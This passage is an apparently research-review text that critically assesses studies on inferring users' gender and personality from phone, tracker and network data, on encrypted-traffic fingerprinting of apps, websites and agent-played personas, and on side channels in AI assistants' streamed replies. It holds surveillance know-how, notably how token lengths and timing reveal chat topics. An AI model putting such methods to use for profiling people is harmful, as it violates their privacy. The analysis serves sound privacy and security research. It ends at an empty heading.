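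They trained classifiers on half of the users, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits. The version they chose for closer study was about 70% accurate, compared with 60% for calling everyone a man. This ten-point gain understates the classifier's performance, because it recognised 70% of the men and 70% of the women. Its balanced accuracy was therefore also 70%, against a baseline of 50%. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 75% over the five splits, about as much variation as one would expect with roughly 109 people in each test.

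Seneviratne and colleagues appear to have picked the most predictive words using all 218 users, including those they later tested on, which could have inflated the result. But a classifier that used only app-store categories, which needed no such selection, scored 71.5%, so the finding doesn't depend on the words.

Studies with larger datasets give similar results. Seneviratne and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study that predicted gender with about 75% accuracy from a year of browsing history from 250,000 people. In *You Are What Apps You Use*, Malmi and Weber used app lists, as Seneviratne and colleagues did, and predicted gender with 82.3% accuracy. Income was the hardest to predict, at 60.3%. It is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring occupation, but it is a rather weak proxy.

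Compared with these results, the 61% for gender in the Spanish traffic study looks like an underestimate, perhaps because the study was so small. Men's and women's choices of apps and websites probably differ enough to predict gender correctly for seven or eight people in ten.

### How much of the app list a network can recover

A network observer doesn't have the list of installed apps and has to infer it from traffic data such as domain names. In *Digital Phenotyping via Passive Network Traffic Monitoring*, Mahmood, David and colleagues (2026) routed New York University students' phones through a VPN for a planned two weeks. Of the 38 students who consented, 29 supplied valid data. The server kept the time, the destination's domain name and the number of packets and bytes, which the researchers liken to what Internet providers and carriers routinely observe.

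The researchers linked domains to apps using Apple's App Privacy Report, an iPhone record of the domains each app has contacted. They gathered these reports from 15 participants' phones and from the research team's own phones, where they had used several hundred apps for about a minute each. The combined list had 424 apps and 3,788 domains. About two-thirds of the domains were each linked to only one app. The rest were shared, mostly because many apps rely on the same hosting, advertising and analytics companies.

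Shared domains carried nearly all the data, and only 1.47% of the uploaded bytes went to domains that belonged to a single app. Yet 98.7% of ten-minute periods included traffic to at least one single-app domain. An observer could therefore seldom measure how much someone used an app, but could often tell that it was on the phone and when it was active.

The 98.7% is less impressive than it sounds. One app that checks for messages every few minutes would be enough to produce it, even if the observer missed every other app on the phone. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot reliably distinguish use from background activity. A domain that is unique among 424 apps may also not be unique among the million or more in an app store, which is the usual weakness of a closed-world test. In a smaller set of 47 apps, the domains were enough to identify about 30. Longer, real use by the participants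 made only one more identifiable.

Mahmood and colleagues also described each student's daily rhythm by the average correlation between one day's activity and the next day's, and by the strength of the 24-hour cycle in the data. An algorithm then sorted the students into a more regular group and a more irregular one. The researchers had told it to find two groups, so the split is not evidence that two types of student exist. One student they describe in detail was active mostly by day and often used games and business apps. Another was on social media at odd hours of the night and relied more on food delivery.

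The study didn't try to guess personality from these habits, though someone else might. The students took no personality test, and the researchers ran no statistical tests and made no predictions. The record was also incomplete, covering 74% of the hours on average, and seven students said they had sometimes turned the VPN off, for instance while banking. A carrier would see more, because its customers can't turn it off. Other researchers have gone further. Mahmood and colleagues' seven-week study of students' stress and sleep cites work that used network data to classify people as depressed or not.

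### Personality from call records

Call records show whom a person called or texted, when, and for how long. In *Predicting personality using novel mobile phone-based metrics*, de Montjoye, Quoidbach and colleagues (2013) presented what they called the first evidence that such records reliably predict personality, using only measures that any carrier could compute. They sorted people into three classes for each trait. Their average accuracy was 53%, a relative improvement they reported as "42% better than random", and their best result was 61%.

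Five years later, Mønsted, Mollgaard and Mathiesen (2018), in *Phone-based metric as a predictor for basic personality traits*, repeated the analysis with far more people and found that most of the effect disappeared. They had given phones to first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark and collected data over two years. After they removed students who had barely used the phone, 636 remained. The data included calls, texts, location, Facebook friends and which other participants were nearby, as detected by Bluetooth. The students took the Big Five Inventory, and the researchers divided them into low, middle and high thirds on each trait.

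Mønsted and colleagues suspected that the earlier scores came from how researchers had chosen their features. With dozens of measures and few people, some measures will correlate with a trait by accident. If a researcher picks the best measures using everyone's data, including that of the people in the test set, these accidental correlations count as successful predictions. The proper method is to choose the features again for each round of testing, using only the people in the training set.

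They ran the analysis both ways, on their own data and on a public dataset with 38 usable participants. The table shows the classifier's improvement over a baseline that always guesses the most common third. An improvement of 50% means the classifier was right 1.5 times as often as the baseline.

| | 38 people, features chosen on everyone | 38 people, features chosen on training set | 636 people, features chosen on everyone | 636 people, features chosen on training set |
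| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 35% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Conscientiousness | 17% | 5% | −2% | −1% |
| Extraversion | 49% | −9% | 37% | 36% |
| Agreeableness | 18% | −5% | 8% | 0% |
| Neuroticism | 37% | 13% | 6% | −1% |

With 38 people, the faulty method made all five traits look predictable. With the proper method, none of the results could be distinguished from noise, because the margins of error were 17 points or more. With 636 people, the choice of method mattered much less, and only extraversion was clearly predictable with either one. This comes close to showing directly that a small study can produce results for all five traits from very little signal. The study by Park and colleagues, with only 61 people, ran a milder form of the same risk.

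Mønsted and colleagues also considered whether the questionnaire was at fault, since reducing 44 answers to five scores loses information. They tried several other ways of summarising the answers. The predictions improved, but they still worked mainly for the items about extraversion.

A 36% improvement over a baseline of about one-third means the classifier put roughly 45% of the students in the right third for extraversion. A carrier may not be able to match even that, because the data included the number of Facebook friends, which call records don't show. The researchers also expected the number of new contacts in the first months of university to matter. A carrier could count those, but first-year students in a new city are an unusually good group for studying them.

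### Personality from everything a phone records

For his doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, *Differential Human Factors in User Data*, Stachl (2016) extracted 679 measures from people's phones, covering communication, movement, apps, music, camera use and activity by day and night. He tried three kinds of classifier and chose their settings using only the training data. He could predict only two narrow traits better than chance, dutifulness and deliberation, both parts of conscientiousness. The most useful measures concerned how regular a person's habits were, which fits the role of weekday mornings in Park and colleagues' result for conscientiousness.

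In another part of the thesis, Stachl had 145 people drive a simulator for 20 minutes. A classifier then correctly identified the gender of new drivers in 81% of cases from their acceleration, speed, steering and pedal use. The contrast with the phone results is striking because he had much more data on the phone users.

The team then recruited 624 volunteers for a larger project, and Stachl said the data allowed conclusions about "most of the major dimensions of personality", according to LMU's *The most personal device*. The volunteers' phones logged 25 million events over 30 days. The median correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.37 for the Big Five and 0.40 for narrower traits. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in people's scores.

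Converting this correlation into an accuracy makes it easier to compare with the other studies. If predictions and scores both follow a bell curve, the probability that the two put a person in the same half is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. For r = 0.37 this gives 62%. An accuracy of 69%, which Park and colleagues reported for extraversion from nothing but the times of web requests, would need a correlation of about 0.56. It would be surprising if timestamps from 61 people really contained a stronger signal than a month of apps, music, movement and calls from 624. A true figure nearer 60% seems more likely.

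When people are split into thirds, the same kind of calculation puts about 44% of them in the right one, close to the 45% that Mønsted and colleagues found for extraversion. The two largest phone studies therefore found a signal of about the same strength, but for different numbers of traits. The difference in data may explain this. The Danish study recorded mainly social contact and movement, which unsurprisingly reflect sociability and little else. The Munich project also recorded which apps people used and what music they listened to, which are more likely to reveal a trait such as openness. If so, a network observer who can see domain names has a better chance of inferring traits other than extraversion than one who has only call records, but a worse chance than someone with data from the phone itself.

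### Personality from activity trackers

Activity trackers collect data about the body rather than the phone. For *Watch your Watch* (2023), Zufferey, Humbert and colleagues gave Fitbits to more than 200 volunteers and recorded their steps, heart rate, sleep and activities, along with the device's battery level, for four months. The volunteers also took a 240-item personality questionnaire, and the researchers tried to predict from the Fitbit data whether each person scored in the low, middle or high third on each of the Big Five traits.

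They predicted extraversion, neuroticism and openness better than chance, but not conscientiousness or agreeableness, and they say accuracy was not high for any trait. Step counts mattered most for extraversion and neuroticism, and heart rate for openness. Their leave-one-out testing tends to lower scores, so it is unlikely to explain the three positive results.

Zufferey and colleagues also reviewed the earlier phone studies. They accepted the criticism that Mønsted and colleagues had made of the study by De Montjoye and colleagues, and applied it to two more studies, including one that had reported an average accuracy of 72% with two classes per trait. Among the three-class phone studies, they regarded only the Danish results as a fair comparison with their own, and they reported higher accuracy on all five traits. The two groups of volunteers used different devices and answered different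 questionnaires, though, so this doesn't establish that a wristband reveals more than a phone.

The studies differ most on conscientiousness. It was the trait best predicted from web headers in the Spanish study and the only one predicted with any success in Stachl's thesis, but predictions failed on both the Danish data and the tracker data. Agreeableness was harder to predict. Predictions failed on the Danish and tracker data and were poor on the Spanish traffic. The exception is Khwaja and Matic's phone-sensor study, which reported success on all five traits. Studies several times larger found less, so its scores are probably too high.

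Fitbit has its users' heart rates and step counts, and so may any app to which a user has granted access, but a passive observer on the network normally would not. Zufferey and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of tracker owners shared their data with at least one such app, and people who share tend to forget that they do. Nearly half of their own volunteers thought that nobody could infer personality from tracker data, and almost two-thirds said they would be worried if somebody could.

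## Laboratory experiments that recognise apps, websites and browsing styles

An observer who can read domain names can often tell which apps are on a phone. When a VPN or Encrypted Client Hello hides the names, the observer can still try to recognise an app or website from the sizes, timing and directions of its packets, a technique called traffic fingerprinting. Researchers have studied it mostly in laboratories, where they generate the traffic themselves and so know what each recording contains.

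### How traffic fingerprinting works

NetScope, a 2016 system that recognises what someone is doing inside an app, illustrates the procedure. Saltaformaggio, Choi and colleagues describe it in *Eavesdropping on Fine-Grained User Activities Within Smartphone Apps Over Encrypted Network Traffic*. They wanted it to recognise 35 activities, such as playing a YouTube video or chatting in a dating app. They first performed each activity four times on one Samsung phone, recorded the packet headers at a Wi-Fi access point, and labelled each recording with the activity's name.

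Next they separated the traffic by server, because an app often contacts several at once, and cut it into five-millisecond intervals. They described each interval with 26 numerical features, including the average gap between packets, the phone's share of the bytes sent, and the mix of packet sizes. They left out the raw number of packets because it would make a long text message look like a different activity from a short one.

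They grouped similar intervals into clusters and trained the classifier on which clusters each activity produces. A cluster that appears in only one activity is stronger evidence than one that appears in many.

The final test used new traces from seven project members, who used the apps on their own phones and produced 667 activities to detect. NetScope achieved 78% precision and 76% recall. All the training traffic came from one Android phone, but two of the test phones were iPhones, so NetScope had learned something about the apps and not just about one handset.

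AppScanner, another system from the same period, identifies the app rather than what the user is doing in it. Its main difficulty is that many apps share advertising and analytics code, which produces nearly identical traffic in all of them. The extended version, described in *Robust Smartphone App Identification Via Encrypted Network Traffic Analysis* (2017), learns to recognise this ambiguous traffic and handle it separately. The paper also reports that an app's fingerprint often remains recognisable when the phone or app version changes.

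Researchers have since applied the same procedure to AI assistants, with conversation topics or agents as the labels.

### From an app to a trait

Some apps reveal a trait directly. NetScope's test set included an app for HIV monitoring and the campaign apps of the politicians Bernie Sanders and Ben Carson. Conti and colleagues note that app identification can reveal that a particular person has dating, health or religious apps on their phone.

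The link between an app and a trait such as gender is usually statistical, and errors in recognising the app add to errors in guessing the trait. Suppose 90% of an app's users are women, and 78% of a classifier's identifications of that app are correct. If the mistaken identifications come equally from men and women, the chance that an identified user is a woman is 0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.50, or about 81%. But if the app is so rare that only 8% of identifications are correct, the chance falls to 53%, and the observer has learned almost nothing about the user's gender.

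### Recognising people from Wi-Fi signals

*Smartphone User Fingerprinting on Wireless Traffic* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes U-Print, a system that uses apps and actions to recognise individual people. The paper assumes an attacker outside the room who doesn't have the Wi-Fi password. A laptop with a suitable wireless card can record the signals, but Wi-Fi encryption hides even the IP addresses, leaving only the device addresses and the time, size and direction of each frame (the unit in which Wi-Fi sends data). Most Android phones change their device address about once a day, so the attacker can't use it to follow someone through the week.

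For the training data, one person used 40 popular apps on a single phone for two and a half hours each, while a logging app recorded every tap. The researchers matched the log to the traffic to identify the app and action, such as skipping a song or writing a comment, behind each second of traffic. They trained one neural network to identify the app from 30 consecutive frames, and five others, one for each category of app, to identify the action from five seconds of traffic.

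| | Familiar apps only | Including 10 unfamiliar apps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App recognised | 98.7% | 87.6% |
| Action recognised | 96.8% | 86.1% |

In the right-hand column, the system's answer for an unfamiliar app or action counted as correct only if it was "unknown". A version that could not answer "unknown" still recognised apps with 82.3% accuracy, because most of the traffic came from the 40 familiar apps. A phone owner might well use a larger share of apps that the attacker has never recorded.

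U-Print then converts each stretch of traffic into an ordered list of apps and actions, merging consecutive repeats. It sorts runs of 20 entries into clusters, one for each person, and estimates the number of people by finding the number of clusters that best separates the runs. To identify someone later, it finds the cluster closest to a new run.

Huang and colleagues tested this for a week in three campus offices, where 12 volunteers used whatever apps they liked. U-Print identified the right person 98.4% of the time. The offices held only three, four and five people, so random guessing would have been right 20% to 33% of the time. Accuracy was about 99% in the two smaller offices and 97.4% in the largest, and no larger group was tested. Every test sample came from someone U-Print had already profiled, although Huang and colleagues call the result open-world.

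If this result held for larger groups, it would weaken one of the defences that Li and colleagues tested on their campus network. That defence changed the device address to break a long record into pieces, but an observer who recognised the owner's habits could rejoin them.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the profiles could reveal age, gender, health or sexual orientation, but they did not try to predict any of these traits. Twelve people would have been too few to test this, especially as ten of them were between 22 and 25.

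### When training and test traffic are too alike

Huang and colleagues trained on 60% of their data and tested on the other 40%, but they do not say whether parts of the same recording could end up in both sets. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It re-tested AppScanner's original method, which summarises packet sizes in 18 statistics, on two public datasets, changing only how the data was divided between training and testing.

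One dataset has 75 recordings from a 5G network, each of a single app. The other covers four weeks of traffic on a national research network. The task in both was to identify the type of service, such as online games or video calls. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| How the researchers divided the data | 5G recordings | Research network |
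| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.996 | 0.768 |
| Each recording, or each day, entirely in training or entirely in testing | 0.640 | 0.772 |
| Each server entirely in training or entirely in testing | 0.711 | 0.566 |

Each 5G recording contains only one app, so a classifier can get the right answer from anything peculiar to the recording, such as the state of the network at the time. With a random split, a simple classifier that received only the recording's identification number scored 0.983. The drop to 0.640 also occurred because several apps had only one or two recordings, so keeping recordings whole sometimes left an app out of training completely. In one split, the classifier had to recognise Roblox as a "metaverse" service when the only metaverse app in its training data was Zepeto.

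On the research network, keeping each day's traffic together made no difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar servers. Researchers therefore have to find out what leaks the answer in their own data before deciding how to divide it. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) makes the related point that keeping one kind of related traffic together prevents only that kind of leak.

U-Print's training data resembles the 5G dataset, with 15 ten-minute recordings of each app, all from one phone. Its 98.7% score for recognising apps may therefore be too high.

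### Training on scripts and testing on people

Another problem with website fingerprinting research is that the traffic usually comes from a script that opens pages automatically. Song, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, paid 30 people to browse 20 websites, including YouTube, Reddit and Amazon, for more than 100 hours in total. Classifiers trained on scripted traffic scored up to 98% when tested on scripted traffic, but below 10% on the traffic from these people. The script only followed links, whereas people often spent over ten minutes on one page, scrolling, typing and watching videos.

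Classifiers trained on people's traffic also lost more than 30% of their accuracy when the researchers left one participant out of training and tested on that person. This is some of the best evidence from real people that browsing style affects encrypted traffic, because the differences between individuals were large enough to interfere with recognising the site. It doesn't show whether those differences are related to personality or occupation.

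Collecting human traffic cost about $35 per gigabyte in this study, so the researchers also had AI agents browse the sites, for about $10 per gigabyte. It is unclear how well agent traffic replaces human traffic. According to the abstract, agent traffic raised classifiers' accuracy on human traffic into the 80% range. But according to the introduction, classifiers trained only on agent traffic were at most three times as accurate as those trained on scripted traffic, which would put them below 45%. The higher figure may require some human traffic in the training data.

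### PersonaFingerprint: 15 browsing styles on ten sites

Three of the same researchers, Song, Wang and Martin (2026), then used agents to study browsing style. In *PersonaFingerprint*, they wrote 15 personas, or descriptions of imaginary users, and tested whether a classifier could identify from encrypted traffic which persona an agent was following. The personas include a "Time-Pressed Tech Professional", a "Deep-Dive Academic Researcher", a "Cautious Older Non-Expert User" and a "Price-Sensitive Online Shopper". Each describes the user's background and goals, how fast and how deeply they browse, and what they like and avoid.

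Two agents worked together in a real browser. One, a language model, received the persona's description, a screenshot of the page and a summary of recent actions, and chose the next step, such as reading several critical reviews. The other carried out the instruction by clicking, typing or scrolling. They browsed Amazon, YouTube, Reddit, CNN, Yelp, Bilibili, eBay, Yahoo, Zhihu and LinkedIn, without logging in or buying anything.

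The researchers recorded the traffic and cut it into windows of 1,000 consecutive packets, keeping only each packet's length, direction and the time since the previous one. They collected about 5,000 windows for each persona on each site. A sixteenth class, "other", contained traffic from additional personas. With 10 sites and 16 classes, the total was about 800,000 windows.

A neural network trained on traffic from all the sites together identified the persona about 84% of the time, though the paper also reports 80% for what appears to be the same test. Both are far above the roughly 6% expected from guessing among 16 classes. With a separate classifier for each site, accuracy ranged from 75% on CNN to 92% on Amazon.

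Accuracy across the ten sites rose with the amount of training data, from 55% with 500 training windows per persona to 76% with 2,000 and 84% with 5,000. Song and colleagues regard this as a warning, because agents make labelled traffic easy to produce.

### Persona information in a website classifier

Song and colleagues also tested whether a network trained only on site labels picks up information about personas. The network converts each window into a list of numbers, called a representation, and uses it to name the site. After training the network, the researchers froze it so that it could learn nothing more. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the persona from the representation.

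A probe might succeed mostly because of what it learns in its own training, rather than what the network had already learned. To check for this, the researchers trained an identical probe on an untrained network with random settings. The table compares both probes with a full network trained to recognise personas.

| Persona accuracy | Probe on untrained network | Probe on website network | Full persona network |
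| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 21% | 53% | 92% |
| CNN | 15% | 41% | 75% |
| Yelp | 19% | 39% | 88% |
| YouTube | 27% | 49% | 86% |
| Reddit | 12% | 34% | 88% |

Learning to recognise websites added 20 to 32 percentage points, probably because a network that can distinguish video from product pages or scrolling also represents what the user is doing, which differs between personas. Someone who already has a website classifier could therefore adapt it to recognise personas, though they would still need labelled examples.

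The researchers also trained one network for both tasks. As they gave personas more weight in training, persona accuracy rose from about 45% to about 80%, while website accuracy fell from about 90% to about 75%.

### What the persona classifier recognises

Song and colleagues put all the windows from each browsing session into the same set, whether training, validation or testing. The classifier therefore never saw other parts of a test session during training, which rules out the simplest kind of leak as an explanation for the result.

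But every session for a given persona followed the same written description, so the experiment shows only that traffic can separate those 15 descriptions. The classifier learned from sessions with one description of a price-sensitive shopper and then recognised more sessions with the same description. That doesn't show it could recognise price-sensitive shoppers in general, just as recognising one thrifty person on different days wouldn't show that thrifty people have anything in common. A better test would use dozens of descriptions of price-sensitive shoppers and keep some out of training.

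Each persona also combines several characteristics. The tech professional is short of time and the academic reads at length, so a classifier could separate them by pace without detecting anything related to their occupations. A language model playing a cautious older person behaves as the description and its training data suggest such a person would. The researchers checked that the agents' behaviour matched the descriptions, and the full persona prompts raised the match from about 0.6 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the agents followed instructions, but not that real older people browse the same way.

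The windows are also very short. A thousand packets usually carry no more than about 1.5 megabytes, which may be only a few seconds of video. Patience or thoroughness would be hard to detect in so little traffic. The classifier may instead be detecting which parts of a site each persona prefers, such as videos or written reviews, which would still be a privacy leak but a less surprising one.

The order in which the researchers collected the data could matter too, but the paper does not describe it. If they ran one persona's sessions on Monday and another's on Tuesday, the classifier could have learned to recognise the day, even with whole sessions kept together. As a quick check for this kind of problem, Sharma and colleagues propose testing how well a simple classifier does when given only an identifier, such as the recording date.

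The "other" class is meant to show how the classifier handles unfamiliar users. The classifier assigned about 34% of that class's windows to one of the 15 named personas, so a person who fits none of them could easily receive a misleading profile. The real risk may be higher, because the classifier was trained on "other" examples, apparently from the same additional personas used in the test. A stricter test would use personas that were not in the training data.

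Song and colleagues report no results on human traffic and list testing with real users as future work. They found earlier that classifiers do worse on new people, which is a reason to expect a large drop in performance on human traffic.

### Why scores fall on real networks

Even a well-designed laboratory test can overstate accuracy. The best measurements of this come from Tor, an anonymity network that sends traffic in equal-sized cells through three volunteer-run servers called relays. The operator of the first relay can see the user's IP address but not the destination, so they would have to use fingerprinting to identify the site.

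In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) ran a first relay in Canada and recorded real Tor users' traffic as background, without storing their IP addresses. Automated browsers in several countries visited 103 selected pages at least 200 times each. The researchers trained five attacks on visits from Australia and tested them on visits from Canada. With ten background page loads for every visit to a selected page, the best attack, Deep Fingerprinting, had 96% precision and 92% recall.

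Two newer attacks had beaten Deep Fingerprinting on a standard laboratory dataset, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.95, but in this test they scored 0.05 and 0.01. Both depend heavily on timing, while Deep Fingerprinting uses only the order of incoming and outgoing cells. A round trip to the relay took 223 milliseconds from Australia and 68 from Canada. When the researchers trained the attacks on traffic from both countries, all five worked well again. PersonaFingerprint also uses the time between packets, so it might fail in the same way on an unfamiliar network.

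Precision also depends on the base rate. Shadbeh and colleagues calculate it as

R / (R + W + r × F),

where R is the share of visits to selected pages that the attack identifies correctly, W is the share it assigns to the wrong selected page, F is the share of other page loads it flags by mistake, and r is the number of other page loads for each visit to a selected page. With R at 0.90 and F at 0.002, precision was about 80% for r = 100. If r were 1,000, the formula would give at most 0.9 / (0.9 + 2), or 31%, so more than two-thirds of the identifications would be wrong.

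Fingerprints also go out of date as websites change. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) uses the term "concept drift" for a change in the relationship between traffic and its label. In the study by Shadbeh and colleagues, Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.85 after two months and 0.69 after six. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 attacks on traffic from 102 websites over 16 months. The most accurate, Robust Fingerprinting, averaged 69% on the later traffic. Retraining can limit the decline, but even with ten fresh visits to each site, the same attack reached only 70% at the end of the period.

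Mixed traffic is another difficulty. When Deng and colleagues combined visits from two to five browser tabs, ARES, an attack designed for this, scored 0.78 out of 1 for average precision. Robust Fingerprinting, the best at handling old traffic, scored 0.03. On phones, much of the mixing comes from background apps. Huang and colleagues found that U-Print was only about three percentage points worse at recognising two messaging apps when a music app was playing in the background, but they acknowledge that it has trouble with heavily overlapping traffic.

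Deng and colleagues also ran an open-world test with genuine Tor traffic. The best attack achieved only about 50% precision with one unselected visit for every selected one, far below the 96% that Shadbeh and colleagues reported at a harder ratio of ten to one. Part of the gap is probably because Shadbeh and colleagues trained on at least 200 clean visits to each individual page, while Deng and colleagues had about 100 visits for each website, and different pages on a website can produce very different traffic. An attacker looking for one particular page is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who wants to know every site a person visits, and profiling someone's personality or occupation would usually require the broader record.

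PersonaFingerprint avoids mixed traffic by taking each window from a single connection. Song and colleagues say an observer could use the attack against people on Tor or a VPN. But a VPN puts all of a phone's connections into one tunnel, so an outside observer would see packets from the website, messaging apps and background updates together. That observer could not extract the windows the classifier needs, unless the agents themselves browsed through a tunnel, which the paper doesn't report.

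## Experiments on AI chat traffic: recovering topics and text

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether the encrypted traffic of AI assistants reveals a conversation's topic, or even its words. Assistants send their answers in small pieces as they generate them, so their traffic reflects the text more closely than an ordinary web page's traffic does.

### From words to packet sizes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A common word is usually a single token that includes the space before it, while a rarer word may take two or three. The model generates one token at a time, and a long answer can take many seconds. Most assistants therefore stream the answer, sending each piece as soon as it is ready.

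Suppose an assistant answers a question about a sore joint with "Rest your knee for two days." The server sends each token in its own message, along with 120 bytes of other data, such as labels. Encryption hides the letters but barely changes the sizes of the messages. Some services send only the new token each time, and others resend the whole answer so far.

| Token | Rest | your | knee | for | two | days | . |
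| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters, including the space | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Bytes, if each message has only the new token | 124 | 125 | 125 | 124 | 124 | 125 | 121 |
| Bytes, if each message repeats the answer so far | 124 | 129 | 134 | 138 | 142 | 147 | 148 |

An observer can get the same list of lengths by subtracting the 120 bytes in the first case or the size of the previous message in the second. The list isn't enough to identify the sentence, because "Call your boss for new keys." has the same lengths.

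The speed of the answer also depends on the text. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. The tokens it accepts come out together, and drafting restarts at the first one it rejects. A small model might well predict "days" after "for two", but it is less likely to predict "knee". Predictable text therefore tends to arrive faster, in bursts of several tokens.

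### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, examined 16 assistant services and found that 11 of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, exposed token lengths. They then tried to reconstruct the text from those lengths.

The number of possible sentences is enormous. In an example from Weiss and colleagues, a sentence missing one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun has nearly 800,000 possible completions in English. But assistants' replies are more predictable than this number suggests, because they reuse stock phrases and often begin by restating the question.

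The researchers treated the problem as translating a list of token lengths into English. They trained language models on about 550,000 GPT-4 answers paired with their token lengths. They cut each answer into segments at punctuation marks, which are easy to find because almost no other tokens are one character long. One model reconstructed the first segment, and a second reconstructed each later segment using the previous guess as context.

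They scored each reconstruction with software that rates how close two texts are in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, and counted any score above 0.5 as a success. The table gives the results for 10,000 GPT-4 answers that were not in the models' training data.

| | Opening segment | Whole answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity above 0.5 | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Similarity above 0.9 | 28.9% | 5.5% |
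| Correct to the letter | 13.8% | 0.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack reconstructs 29% of an assistant's responses and reveals the topic of 55%, but both figures apply only to the responses' opening segments. Later works repeat the claim without this qualification, sometimes with slightly different numbers. For example, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives 27% and 53% of responses.

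The threshold for success is also low. One reconstruction passed with a score of 0.66 even though it changed a sentence about alcohol and the liver into one about alcohol and sleep. Another passed after turning an answer about foods that help with concentration into one about foods that help with weight loss. In both cases, an observer would learn the general subject but would be wrong about the user's specific concern.

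Those tests used perfect lists of lengths. On traffic captured from real services, Weiss and colleagues succeeded with 18% to 53% of opening segments. The rate was lowest for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models, which sent tokens in pairs. It was 36% to 38% for ChatGPT's website, depending on how often the server grouped tokens, and 30% to 41% for Copilot, even though the researchers had trained only on GPT-4's answers. When they trained on general web text instead, success on GPT-4's opening segments fell to 5%. Success therefore depends mostly on knowing how an assistant writes, which anyone can learn by using it.

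### Inferring topics and languages from speed

A service that hides token lengths can still reveal its timing. Carlini and Nasr (2024) studied this in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, at about the same time as Weiss and colleagues. They compared three releases of GPT-4. The first, from June 2023, was equally fast on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program. The April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy ones. OpenAI had presumably adopted methods like speculative decoding, and the traffic revealed more as a result.

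Carlini and Nasr first ran their own server with open-source versions of five such methods. A simulated user asked for either medical advice or help with programming, then replied up to eight times. Carlini and Nasr identified the topic from timing alone in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the method, and accuracy rose as the conversation went on.

They then automated a browser on ChatGPT's website and used packet sizes as well as times. From a single answer, a neural network distinguished medical from programming questions 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. They asked each of 40 questions 20 times but don't say whether repeats of the same question were in both the training and test data. If they were, the network may partly have recognised particular questions.

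It also correctly identified a story's language, out of ten, about 49% of the time, against 10% by chance. Russian, Chinese and German were the easiest. Packet sizes probably help with Russian and Chinese, because computers commonly store a Cyrillic letter as two bytes and a Chinese character as three, compared with one for most Latin letters. A user's language is the only demographic clue any of these chat experiments tried to infer.

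Later work on speculative decoding shows that an observer's accuracy depends heavily on the method a service uses. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* tested whether an observer could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, according to its abstract, reprinted in the Schneier on Security blog post *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. With the model's randomness set low, the observer was right 78% to 100% of the time across four methods. At a higher setting, the range was 24% to 99.6%. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, so even the most resistant method leaked some information. However, an observer rarely has a list of 50 prompts that is sure to contain the right one.

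### Whisper Leak: finding one sensitive question

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could pick out the people who ask about one topic, in this case whether money laundering is legal. They didn't try to recover text, and their question is closer to what a government or an Internet provider might want to know. They tested 28 commercially available models from several providers.

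The researchers used a language model to write 100 phrasings of the question and sent each phrasing 100 times to every model, adding stray spaces so that the provider wouldn't reuse a stored answer. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each asked once. They trained classifiers on 80 of the phrasings and tested them on the other 20.

The score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a classifier's average precision as its threshold is lowered from flagging only the likeliest chats to flagging every chat on the topic. About half of the test chats were on the topic, so random guessing would score around 50%. Each score is the best from three kinds of classifier.

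| Model and provider | Tokens per message (estimate) | Sizes only | Times only | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 1.0 | 99.4% | 65.4% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
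| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%. (The paper's text gives the threshold as 98%, but its table doesn't support that.) Packet sizes mattered more than timing for most models. GPT-4o mini scored differently at OpenAI and at Microsoft, so the leak depends on both the model and how the company delivers its answers.

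It is less clear what the classifiers had learned to recognise. Many of the 100 phrasings are nearly identical, such as two that differ only in whether someone "engages in" or "conducts" money laundering, so the test phrasings were very similar to the training ones. Most of the phrasings also ask whether something is a crime, and the answers probably open in much the same way, while the Quora questions range from rainbows to job interviews. A classifier could do well by recognising the typical answer to "Is this illegal?" The experiment didn't include similar questions about other crimes, such as whether tax evasion is illegal, so it can't show whether the classifiers would confuse them with questions about money laundering.

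### When one chat in 10,000 is on the topic

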